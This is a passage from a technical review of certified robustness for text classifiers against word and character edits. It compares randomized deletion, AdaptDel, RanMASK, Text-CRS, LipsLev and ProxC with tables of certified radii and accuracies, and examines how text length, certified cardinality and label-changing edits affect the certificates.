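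The next table gives the median certified radius, in words, that Huang and colleagues report for each deletion rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Spam-assassin is a collection of emails averaging 228 words. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, which they trained further on texts with words deleted at random.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News | IMDB | Spam-assassin | LUN | SatNews |
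|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – (94.8%) | – (93.5%) | – (98.0%) | – (99.2%) | – (94.2%) |
| 80% | 3 | 2 (93.3%) | 1 (89.6%) | 3 (97.8%) | 3 (98.9%) | 2 (95.6%) |
| 90% | 6 | 3 (91.7%) | 2 (88.3%) | 6 (97.8%) | 6 (98.3%) | 5 (93.2%) |
| 95% | 13 | 3 (87.8%) | 3 (85.6%) | 10 (97.8%) | 10 (96.1%) | 8 (92.1%) |
| 99% | 68 | 0 (25.1%) | 6 (68.0%) | 25 (84.2%) | 19 (86.9%) | 16 (85.8%) |

Huang and colleagues' main results are radii of 2 for AG News and IMDB, 6 for Spam-assassin and LUN, and 8 for SatNews. At those settings, clean accuracy is 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points lower than without deletion.

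On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median reaches the ceiling at rates of 80% and 90%. At the 90% rate, a radius of 6 requires the winning class to lead by almost 94 percentage points, and at least half of the texts met that requirement. On IMDB the median stays far below the ceiling. Huang and colleagues suggest that a review's sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", which most of the copies will be missing.

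At a rate of 99%, the classifier receives less than one word of a typical AG News item. Its accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

Sampling also reduces the radius slightly. At a deletion rate of 50%, the ceiling is exactly 1, but the median radius was 0 on all five datasets. A radius of 1 requires a unanimous vote across all possible copies, which no finite sample can prove. Even if all 4,000 sampled copies agree, the lower bound on the winner's share is slightly below 100%, so the radius rounds down to 0.

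Each certificate holds with 95% confidence and takes 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, divided between one sample for choosing the label and another for calculating the radius. If the two samples favour different labels, Huang and colleagues set the radius to zero. At a deletion rate of 90%, certification on an A100 processor took 2.4 seconds for an average AG News text and 5.8 seconds for a SatNews article.

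### Comparison with other smoothing methods

Covering insertions and deletions did little to reduce the certified radius. Huang and colleagues compared their method, randomized deletion, with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. The placeholders keep every other word in position, so RanMASK certifies only substitutions, while randomized deletion also certifies insertions and deletions. At the highlighted settings, RanMASK's median radii were 2, 2, 6, 6 and 7, and randomized deletion's were 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8. On the short AG News texts, RanMASK did better at a rate of 90%, with a median radius of 4 compared with 3 for deletion.

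Text-CRS, another smoothing method, has separate certificates for inserted and deleted words. It treats a deletion partly as a reordering of the text and limits the total distance that words may move. Deleting the first of $n$ words moves its slot to the end and each other word one place forward, for a total distance of $2(n-1)$. Huang and colleagues show that the limit is at most $n$, even when the vote is unanimous. For any text longer than two words, the certificate therefore doesn't cover every deletion of a single word. They find the same problem with insertions.

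A certified radius also provides little information about how a classifier performs against an adversary who makes more edits than the radius covers. On 1,000 AG News texts, an attack that alters characters inside words reduced the accuracy of randomized deletion with a 90% deletion rate from 92.0% to 56.9%. The unprotected classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 43.5%.

### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

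A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. A rate of 95% leaves about 20 words of a 400-word article but only one or two of a 30-word headline and summary. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the rate depend on the length of the text:

$$\text{deletion rate} = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{c}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $c$ is a constant, chosen so that a text of average length gets the rate $p_{\min}$. If the average is 230 words and $p_{\min}$ is 90%, then $c$ is 23. A text of 460 words gets a rate of 95%, which also leaves about 23 words. Texts shorter than average keep the rate $p_{\min}$, because a lower one would shrink their certificates, possibly to zero.

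The simple proof fails if the deletion rate can change. When an adversary adds a word, the altered text gets a slightly higher deletion rate, so the two texts are no longer equally likely to leave the same words behind. The size of the difference depends on how many words are left. Huang and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the winner's votes come from the copies that become rarest after the edit.

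The resulting limits depend only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share in the same order. Checking a radius of $k$ only requires trying every way of dividing $k$ edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, and there are just 45 ways to divide eight edits.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep for each group.

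Huang and colleagues tested both versions on IMDB, LUN, Spam-assassin and a set of Yelp reviews with five ratings. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with RanMASK and a fixed deletion rate, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. In the best case, the median certificate covered $10^{30}$ times as many strings. Most of the gain came from long texts, so the average overstates the benefit for short ones.

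### From word edits to character edits

These experiments split text into words at white space, so one character edit can count as two word edits. Inserting a space turns "together" into "to gether", which takes one word substitution and one word insertion. Deleting the space turns "a part" into "apart", which takes one word substitution and one word deletion. Replacing a letter with a space, or a space with a letter, has the same effects.

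A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits, because the most it can do is split one word or join two. An edit that neither adds nor removes a space amounts to at most one word edit, since it changes, creates or removes a single word.

A certificate for $r$ word edits thus covers $\lfloor r/2 \rfloor$ arbitrary character edits, or $r$ character edits if the adversary can't add or remove spaces. It also covers $u$ edits involving spaces and $v$ other edits together, as long as $2u + v \le r$. The table applies this calculation to the highlighted median radii.

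| Dataset | Deletion rate | Word edits | Arbitrary character edits | Character edits without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| IMDB | 90% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 90% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| LUN | 90% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 8 | 4 | 8 |

These are guaranteed minimums, since several typos in the same word count as only one word edit. But a radius of 2 wouldn't cover two inserted spaces in different words, because they count as four word edits.

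The maximum radii convert to character edits in the same way. At a deletion rate of 80%, no text can have a radius above 3, so this method never certifies two arbitrary character edits. The limit is three character edits at a deletion rate of 90% and six at 95%.

Even after conversion, randomized deletion compares well with LipsLev. The median of 2 for AG News means at least half of the test texts have a certificate for one arbitrary character edit. LipsLev verified 38.80% at one edit, with a classifier 18.5 percentage points less accurate on unmodified text.

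### Deleting characters instead of words

Randomized deletion can also remove individual characters, in which case the radius counts character edits directly and needs no conversion. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried this on their own convolutional networks, with a deletion rate of 90% and the same sample sizes as in *CERT-ED*. The table shows the results for one network variant.

| Dataset | LipsLev, k = 1 | LipsLev, k = 2 | Deletion, clean accuracy | Deletion, k = 1 | Deletion, k = 2 |
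|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38.80% | 13.93% | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% |
| SST-2 | 14.57% | 0.73% | 59.17% | 22.40% | 4.86% |
| IMDB | 8.67% | 0.87% | 48.36% | 33.67% | 18.43% |
| Fake-News | 87.33% | 71.33% | 75.33% | 62.67% | 57.33% |

Deleting characters was much worse than LipsLev on AG News and Fake-News, but better on SST-2 and IMDB. The IMDB figures are unreliable because the standard deviation across training runs is 27 points at one edit. On SST-2, the clean accuracy of 59.17% is only slightly better than always predicting the same class.

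The comparison probably underestimates how well deletion can work. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it to the networks they had trained for LipsLev, whereas Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on texts with deletions and find that this improves the results. Still, deleting 90% of the characters is likely to reduce a classifier's accuracy more than deleting 90% of the words, because an average SST-2 sentence is left with about ten scattered letters and perhaps no complete word.

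### Certificates that hold on average

Smoothing makes every prediction take thousands of times more computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes ProxC, which replaces most of that computation with a much faster test. The simplest version of the test accepts an input when the classifier's highest score is above a threshold.

ProxC sets the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive. A false approval is an altered input that passes the test even though the alteration has changed its label. ProxC picks the lowest threshold that keeps the rate of false approvals below a chosen limit, allowing for the worst attack within the adversary's budget.

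ProxC's results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, give an idea of the savings. The perturbations are small changes to pixels, and the limit on false approvals is 5%.

| Method | Inputs certified | Network runs to certify | Total runs, including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing for rejected inputs | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

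ProxC's guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate's because it limits the average rate of false approvals over all inputs, rather than covering one particular input. If ProxC approves 56% of inputs, a 5% limit allows up to about 9% of those approvals to be false when an adversary attacks every input. The error rate can also vary between classes or types of input, so most of the false approvals could be for one kind of message.

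It also assumes that the unaltered inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. This is reasonable when an adversary tampers with other people's texts, but a spammer also writes the original message and can choose a kind of message on which the quick test works badly.

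## Does a larger neighbourhood make certification harder?

For a single text, raising the edit budget never makes certification easier, because the larger neighbourhood contains every string in the smaller one. But a long text is often easier to certify than a short one, even though it has more strings within one edit.

A larger ball takes longer to check exhaustively, but a text is robust if no string in the ball changes the label, however large the ball is. For example, suppose a filter flags any text with at least ten exclamation marks. A text with none can't be flagged after only three edits, whether it has 10 characters or 10,000, although the longer text has about a billion times as many strings within three edits.

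### Verified texts are longer on average

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the average lengths, in characters, of the texts they could and couldn't verify at one edit.

| Dataset | Method | Not verified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | exhaustive check | 221.4 | 248.4 |
| AG News | LipsLev | 228.0 | 258.9 |
| SST-2 | exhaustive check | 93.2 | 109.5 |
| SST-2 | LipsLev | 98.3 | 126.8 |

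The number of texts within one edit of a given text grows in proportion to its length. The texts that the exhaustive check verified were longer on average than the others, so they had more neighbours on average, about 12% more on AG News and 17% more on SST-2.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe that verified texts are longer on average because changing a single character is likely to alter the meaning of a longer text less. That's plausible, but the averages are weak evidence for it, because a misclassified text counts as not verified. On AG News, 37.93% of the texts failed the exhaustive check, and the network misclassified 25.20% of all texts before any edit. Misclassified texts make up about two thirds of the "not verified" group on AG News and almost 60% on SST-2. If the network makes more mistakes on short texts, the verified texts would be longer on average even if length had no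 effect on robustness.

Long texts can also be easier to certify because the networks add up the contributions of all the windows in the text. The margin can therefore grow with length, while LipsLev's limit on the effect of one edit stays the same. Writing a text out twice roughly doubles its margin without changing its meaning, because the network counts the same evidence twice. If the margin rises from 1.3 to 2.6 and the limit is 1, the certified radius rises from 1 to 2. Doubling a 100-character text in this way would increase the number of strings the certificate covers from about 19,000 to 718 million, with almost no extra computation.

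Real texts don't repeat themselves like this. A long film review may mix praise and criticism, which pull the margin in opposite directions.

### Length and randomized deletion

Randomized deletion gives some independent evidence, because it uses a different kind of classifier and counts word edits. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues split each test set into quarters by length. The table shows the median certified radius for each quarter at a deletion rate of 90%, with the average number of words in brackets. The radii are calculated from the numbers of covered strings they report.

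| Dataset | Shortest quarter | Second | Third | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2 (27) | 3 (35) | 3 (40) | 4 (51) |
| IMDB | 2 (92) | 2 (147) | 2 (216) | 3 (461) |
| Spam-assassin | 5 (74) | 6 (172) | 6 (282) | 6 (396) |
| LUN | 5 (85) | 6 (226) | 6 (364) | 6 (404) |

On AG News, the certified radius doubles from the shortest quarter of texts to the longest. Clean accuracy rises by less than 4 percentage points, so fewer misclassifications can explain little of the increase. A more likely reason is that deleting 90% of the words leaves about three words of a short text and five of a long one, and five words indicate the topic better than three.

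On Spam-assassin and LUN, the radius reaches 6, the maximum possible at this deletion rate. *AdaptDel* raises the maximum for long texts by deleting more of their words, so the larger certificates that Huang and colleagues report for long texts are partly a result of the design. This works only because long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be classifiable.

The task affects the certified radius more than the length of the text does. IMDB reviews and Spam-assassin emails both average about 230 words, but the median radius is 6 for the emails and only 2 for the reviews. The difference remains when the deletion rate is adjusted to the text. Huang and colleagues report a mean radius of 6.25 for the emails and 2.86 for the reviews when the minimum deletion rate is 90%.

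### Certified cardinality

The number of strings might still be a good measure of what a certificate achieves, even if it is a poor guide to difficulty. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use it this way, calling the number of strings that a certificate covers its certified cardinality.

They introduced it to compare randomized deletion with RanMASK, which certifies only substitutions. A radius of 2 covers more strings when the adversary may also insert and delete words, so comparing the radii alone would undervalue randomized deletion. Researchers who certify image classifiers use a similar measure, the volume of the certified region.

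For RanMASK, an exact formula gives the number of strings within a given Hamming distance. For edit distance, Huang and colleagues use a lower bound based on the smallest ball, which surrounds a text of one repeated symbol. Counting each ball exactly with an automaton would take much longer and raise the count by only about a factor of ten. That estimate agrees with the formulas for the smallest and largest balls, which show that for long texts the true number is at most about $2^k/(k+1)$ times the lower bound. This ratio is 1.3 at a radius of 2, 9 at a radius of 6 and 28 at a radius of 8.

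The next table gives the median certified radius and certified cardinality at the settings that Huang and colleagues highlight.

| Dataset | Randomized deletion: radius | Strings covered | RanMASK: radius | Strings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2 | 4.5 × 10¹² | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| IMDB | 2 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Spam-assassin | 6 | 4.6 × 10³⁸ | 6 | 3.1 × 10³⁷ |
| LUN | 6 | 8.7 × 10³⁷ | 6 | 3.2 × 10³⁴ |
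| SatNews | 8 | 5.8 × 10⁵⁴ | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

The measure makes different certificates comparable. If one certificate covers everything another covers and more, it always gets a higher number on the same text.

However, the number of strings covered can also rise when the guarantee doesn't improve. On LUN, both methods have a median radius of 6, but randomized deletion covers about 2,700 times as many strings. Most of this difference arises because the two medians fall on texts of different lengths; on the same text, the counts would differ by a factor of only about ten. The Spam-assassin emails in the longest quarter have about 400 times as many strings covered as those in the second quarter, although the radius is 6 for both.

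The size of the vocabulary has an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues assume 50,265 possible words, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. With a vocabulary ten times as large, a certificate of radius 8 would cover about $10^8$ times as many strings, but the proof would be the same because it uses only the votes and the deletion rate. These experiments actually treat anything between two spaces as a word, so an adversary could replace a word with a string of any length. Counted that way, every certificate with a radius of at least 1 covers infinitely many strings.

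Another weakness of certified cardinality is that it gives little credit for covering insertions and deletions, although it was introduced to do so. Allowing one more substitution multiplies the count by hundreds of thousands even in a short text, while allowing insertions and deletions at a radius of 2 multiplies it by only 3 or 4. On AG News at a rate of 90%, RanMASK has a radius of 4 and randomized deletion has a radius of 3. RanMASK's certificate covers about 18,000 times as many strings, but they are all the same length as the original text, so it does not cover even a single inserted word.

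Most of the strings also contain words that make no sense in context. Suppose each word in a 38-word news item has ten replacements that a reader would accept. Making up to two of these replacements gives about 71,000 strings, or roughly one in 60 million of those a typical AG News certificate covers.

Large improvements in certified cardinality can therefore be misleading. On LUN, AdaptDel+ raised the median number of strings covered from about $10^{38}$ with a fixed deletion rate to $10^{67}$, while the mean radius rose from 4.94 to 10.69 words. The change in radius is easier to interpret because it means the classifier can withstand about six more word edits on average.

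### Edits that change the right answer

Some texts are hard to certify because a small edit changes their correct label. For example, replacing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good". A classifier that labels both sentences correctly gives them different labels, so no proof technique or amount of computation can certify either one, even at $k = 1$.

The same argument applies to any two texts with different true labels. If they are $d$ edits apart and the classifier labels both correctly, the ball of radius $d$ around each text contains the other, so the certified radius of each is at most $d-1$.

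The two radii together can't exceed that limit either. To see why, turn the first text into the second one edit at a time, using $d$ edits. After $r$ edits, the string is at most $r$ edits from the first text and $d-r$ from the second. If the first text had a certified radius of $r$ and the second had one of at least $d-r$, this string would lie in both balls and would need both labels. The radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ must therefore satisfy

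$$r_1 + r_2 \le d-1.$$

"The film is good" and "The film is awful" are five character edits apart, so their certified radii can add up to at most 4. They could both be 2, or one could be 4 and the other 0. The sentences are one word edit apart, so both radii must be 0 when measured in word edits.

This limit doesn't apply to a classifier that gets one of the texts wrong. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is not good" negative, and that label is certified against one character edit. The classifier must then also label "The film is now good" negative, which is a mistake. The test set probably doesn't contain the second sentence, so the mistake doesn't lower clean accuracy, and the certificate for the first sentence raises verified accuracy.

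*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies this kind of error in image classifiers. Its attack changes what an image shows without changing the classifier's label. This exploits excessive invariance, whereas ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity by making a harmless change that alters the label. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, defences against small changes encouraged the invariance error. The attack could reduce the accuracy of some defended classifiers, including certified ones, to the level of random guessing, measured against the altered images' new true labels.

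The paper's theoretical explanation is that classifiers can rely on "overly-robust features", which stay the same when the true label changes. A text classifier might learn that reviews mentioning a refund are usually negative. Changing "not good" to "now good" leaves the mention of a refund in place, so relying on it makes the classifier easier to certify but wrong about the edited review.

These results are for images and don't show how often the same thing happens in text. The experiments with LipsLev and randomized deletion can't show it either, because they use the original label for every edited string. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to label edited texts.

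The answer would also show how high verified accuracy should be. Suppose 5% of the test texts have a string with a different true label within $k$ edits. A classifier that labels every string correctly can have a verified accuracy of at most 95% at $k$ edits. A verified accuracy of 98% from a sound certifier would mean that the classifier mislabels some of these nearby strings.

The share probably depends on the task. Huang and colleagues point out that fake-news detection, unlike sentiment analysis, typically relies on features spread across the article. In a film review, deleting one letter turns "never dull" into "ever dull", and deleting two turns "unfunny" into "funny". A few typos are much less likely to change an article's topic from football to business.

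A text's length helps certification only if its label depends on many words. Suppose a classifier must decide whether the sender of an email accepted an offer. If the email ends with "I do not accept your offer", changing "not" to "now" reverses the correct answer, however long the email is.

### The gap between attacks and certificates

The limit from true labels applies to every classifier that classifies the relevant texts correctly. An attack can lower this limit for a particular classifier. On AG News at two edits, 46.47% of the texts survived Charmer's attack, and LipsLev verified 13.93%.

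Together, the two results divide the test texts into four groups:

| Outcome at two edits, AG News | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any edit | 25.20% |
| Charmer found a change of label | 28.33% |
| Neither attack nor certificate succeeded | 32.54% |
| LipsLev issued a certificate | 13.93% |

The third group consists of texts that Charmer did not break and LipsLev did not certify. It can contain robust texts that LipsLev is too conservative to certify and vulnerable texts for which Charmer failed to find the damaging edits.

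At one edit, the exhaustive check showed that 23.27 of the 23.40 points in the gap came from LipsLev's conservative bound. That bound probably also explains most of the gap at two edits. Even if Charmer's largest error at one edit, 0.17 points, grew tenfold, about 31 of the 32.54 points would still come from LipsLev. But the error could be larger, because Charmer chooses its edits greedily.

LipsLev allows for the worst possible damage from every edit, so the shortfall can grow with the number of edits allowed. Because of the error in its proof for insertions and deletions, the share of texts with a valid proof may also be below 13.93%, which would widen the shortfall.

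Edits that change the true label don't contribute to the gap. If the classifier correctly changes its answer after such an edit, that counts as a successful attack, so the text belongs to the second group. The 28.33% may therefore include some of these texts, though they are probably rare for news topics.

The gap varies widely between datasets. For each dataset, the next table shows the network variant with the highest clean accuracy. The last two columns give LipsLev's verified accuracy as a share of the accuracy that remained after Charmer's attack.

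| Dataset | Charmer, k = 2 | LipsLev, k = 2 | Gap in points | Share certified, k = 1 | Share certified, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 46.47% | 13.93% | 32.54 | 62% | 30% |
| SST-2 | 30.70% | 0.73% | 29.97 | 30% | 2% |
| IMDB | 59.77% | 5.90% | 53.87 | 47% | 10% |
| Fake-News | 76.00% | 68.67% | 7.33 | 98% | 90% |

The share of texts certified falls on every dataset when the adversary is allowed a second edit. The gap between the share that survives the attack and the share certified is largest on IMDB. IMDB reviews are much longer than AG News items, so length alone doesn't make a certificate tight. On SST-2, LipsLev certifies almost none of the texts that survive the attack, and the gap is slightly smaller than on AG News only because fewer texts survive.

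An attack also gives a useful limit only if it has enough time to search. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues stopped attacks that reached ten minutes and counted them as failures. On SatNews, Clare, an attack that can insert words, ran out of time on every attempt against randomized deletion, so the reported accuracy under attack was 93.2%, the same as the clean accuracy.

The time limit can also distort comparisons by making a slower classifier look more robust, since the attack has time for fewer queries. On AG News, accuracy under Clare was 77.3% for RanMASK and 67.9% for randomized deletion. But Clare made an average of only 4,253 queries to RanMASK, which is slower to run, compared with 8,891 to randomized deletion. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to this difference in queries.
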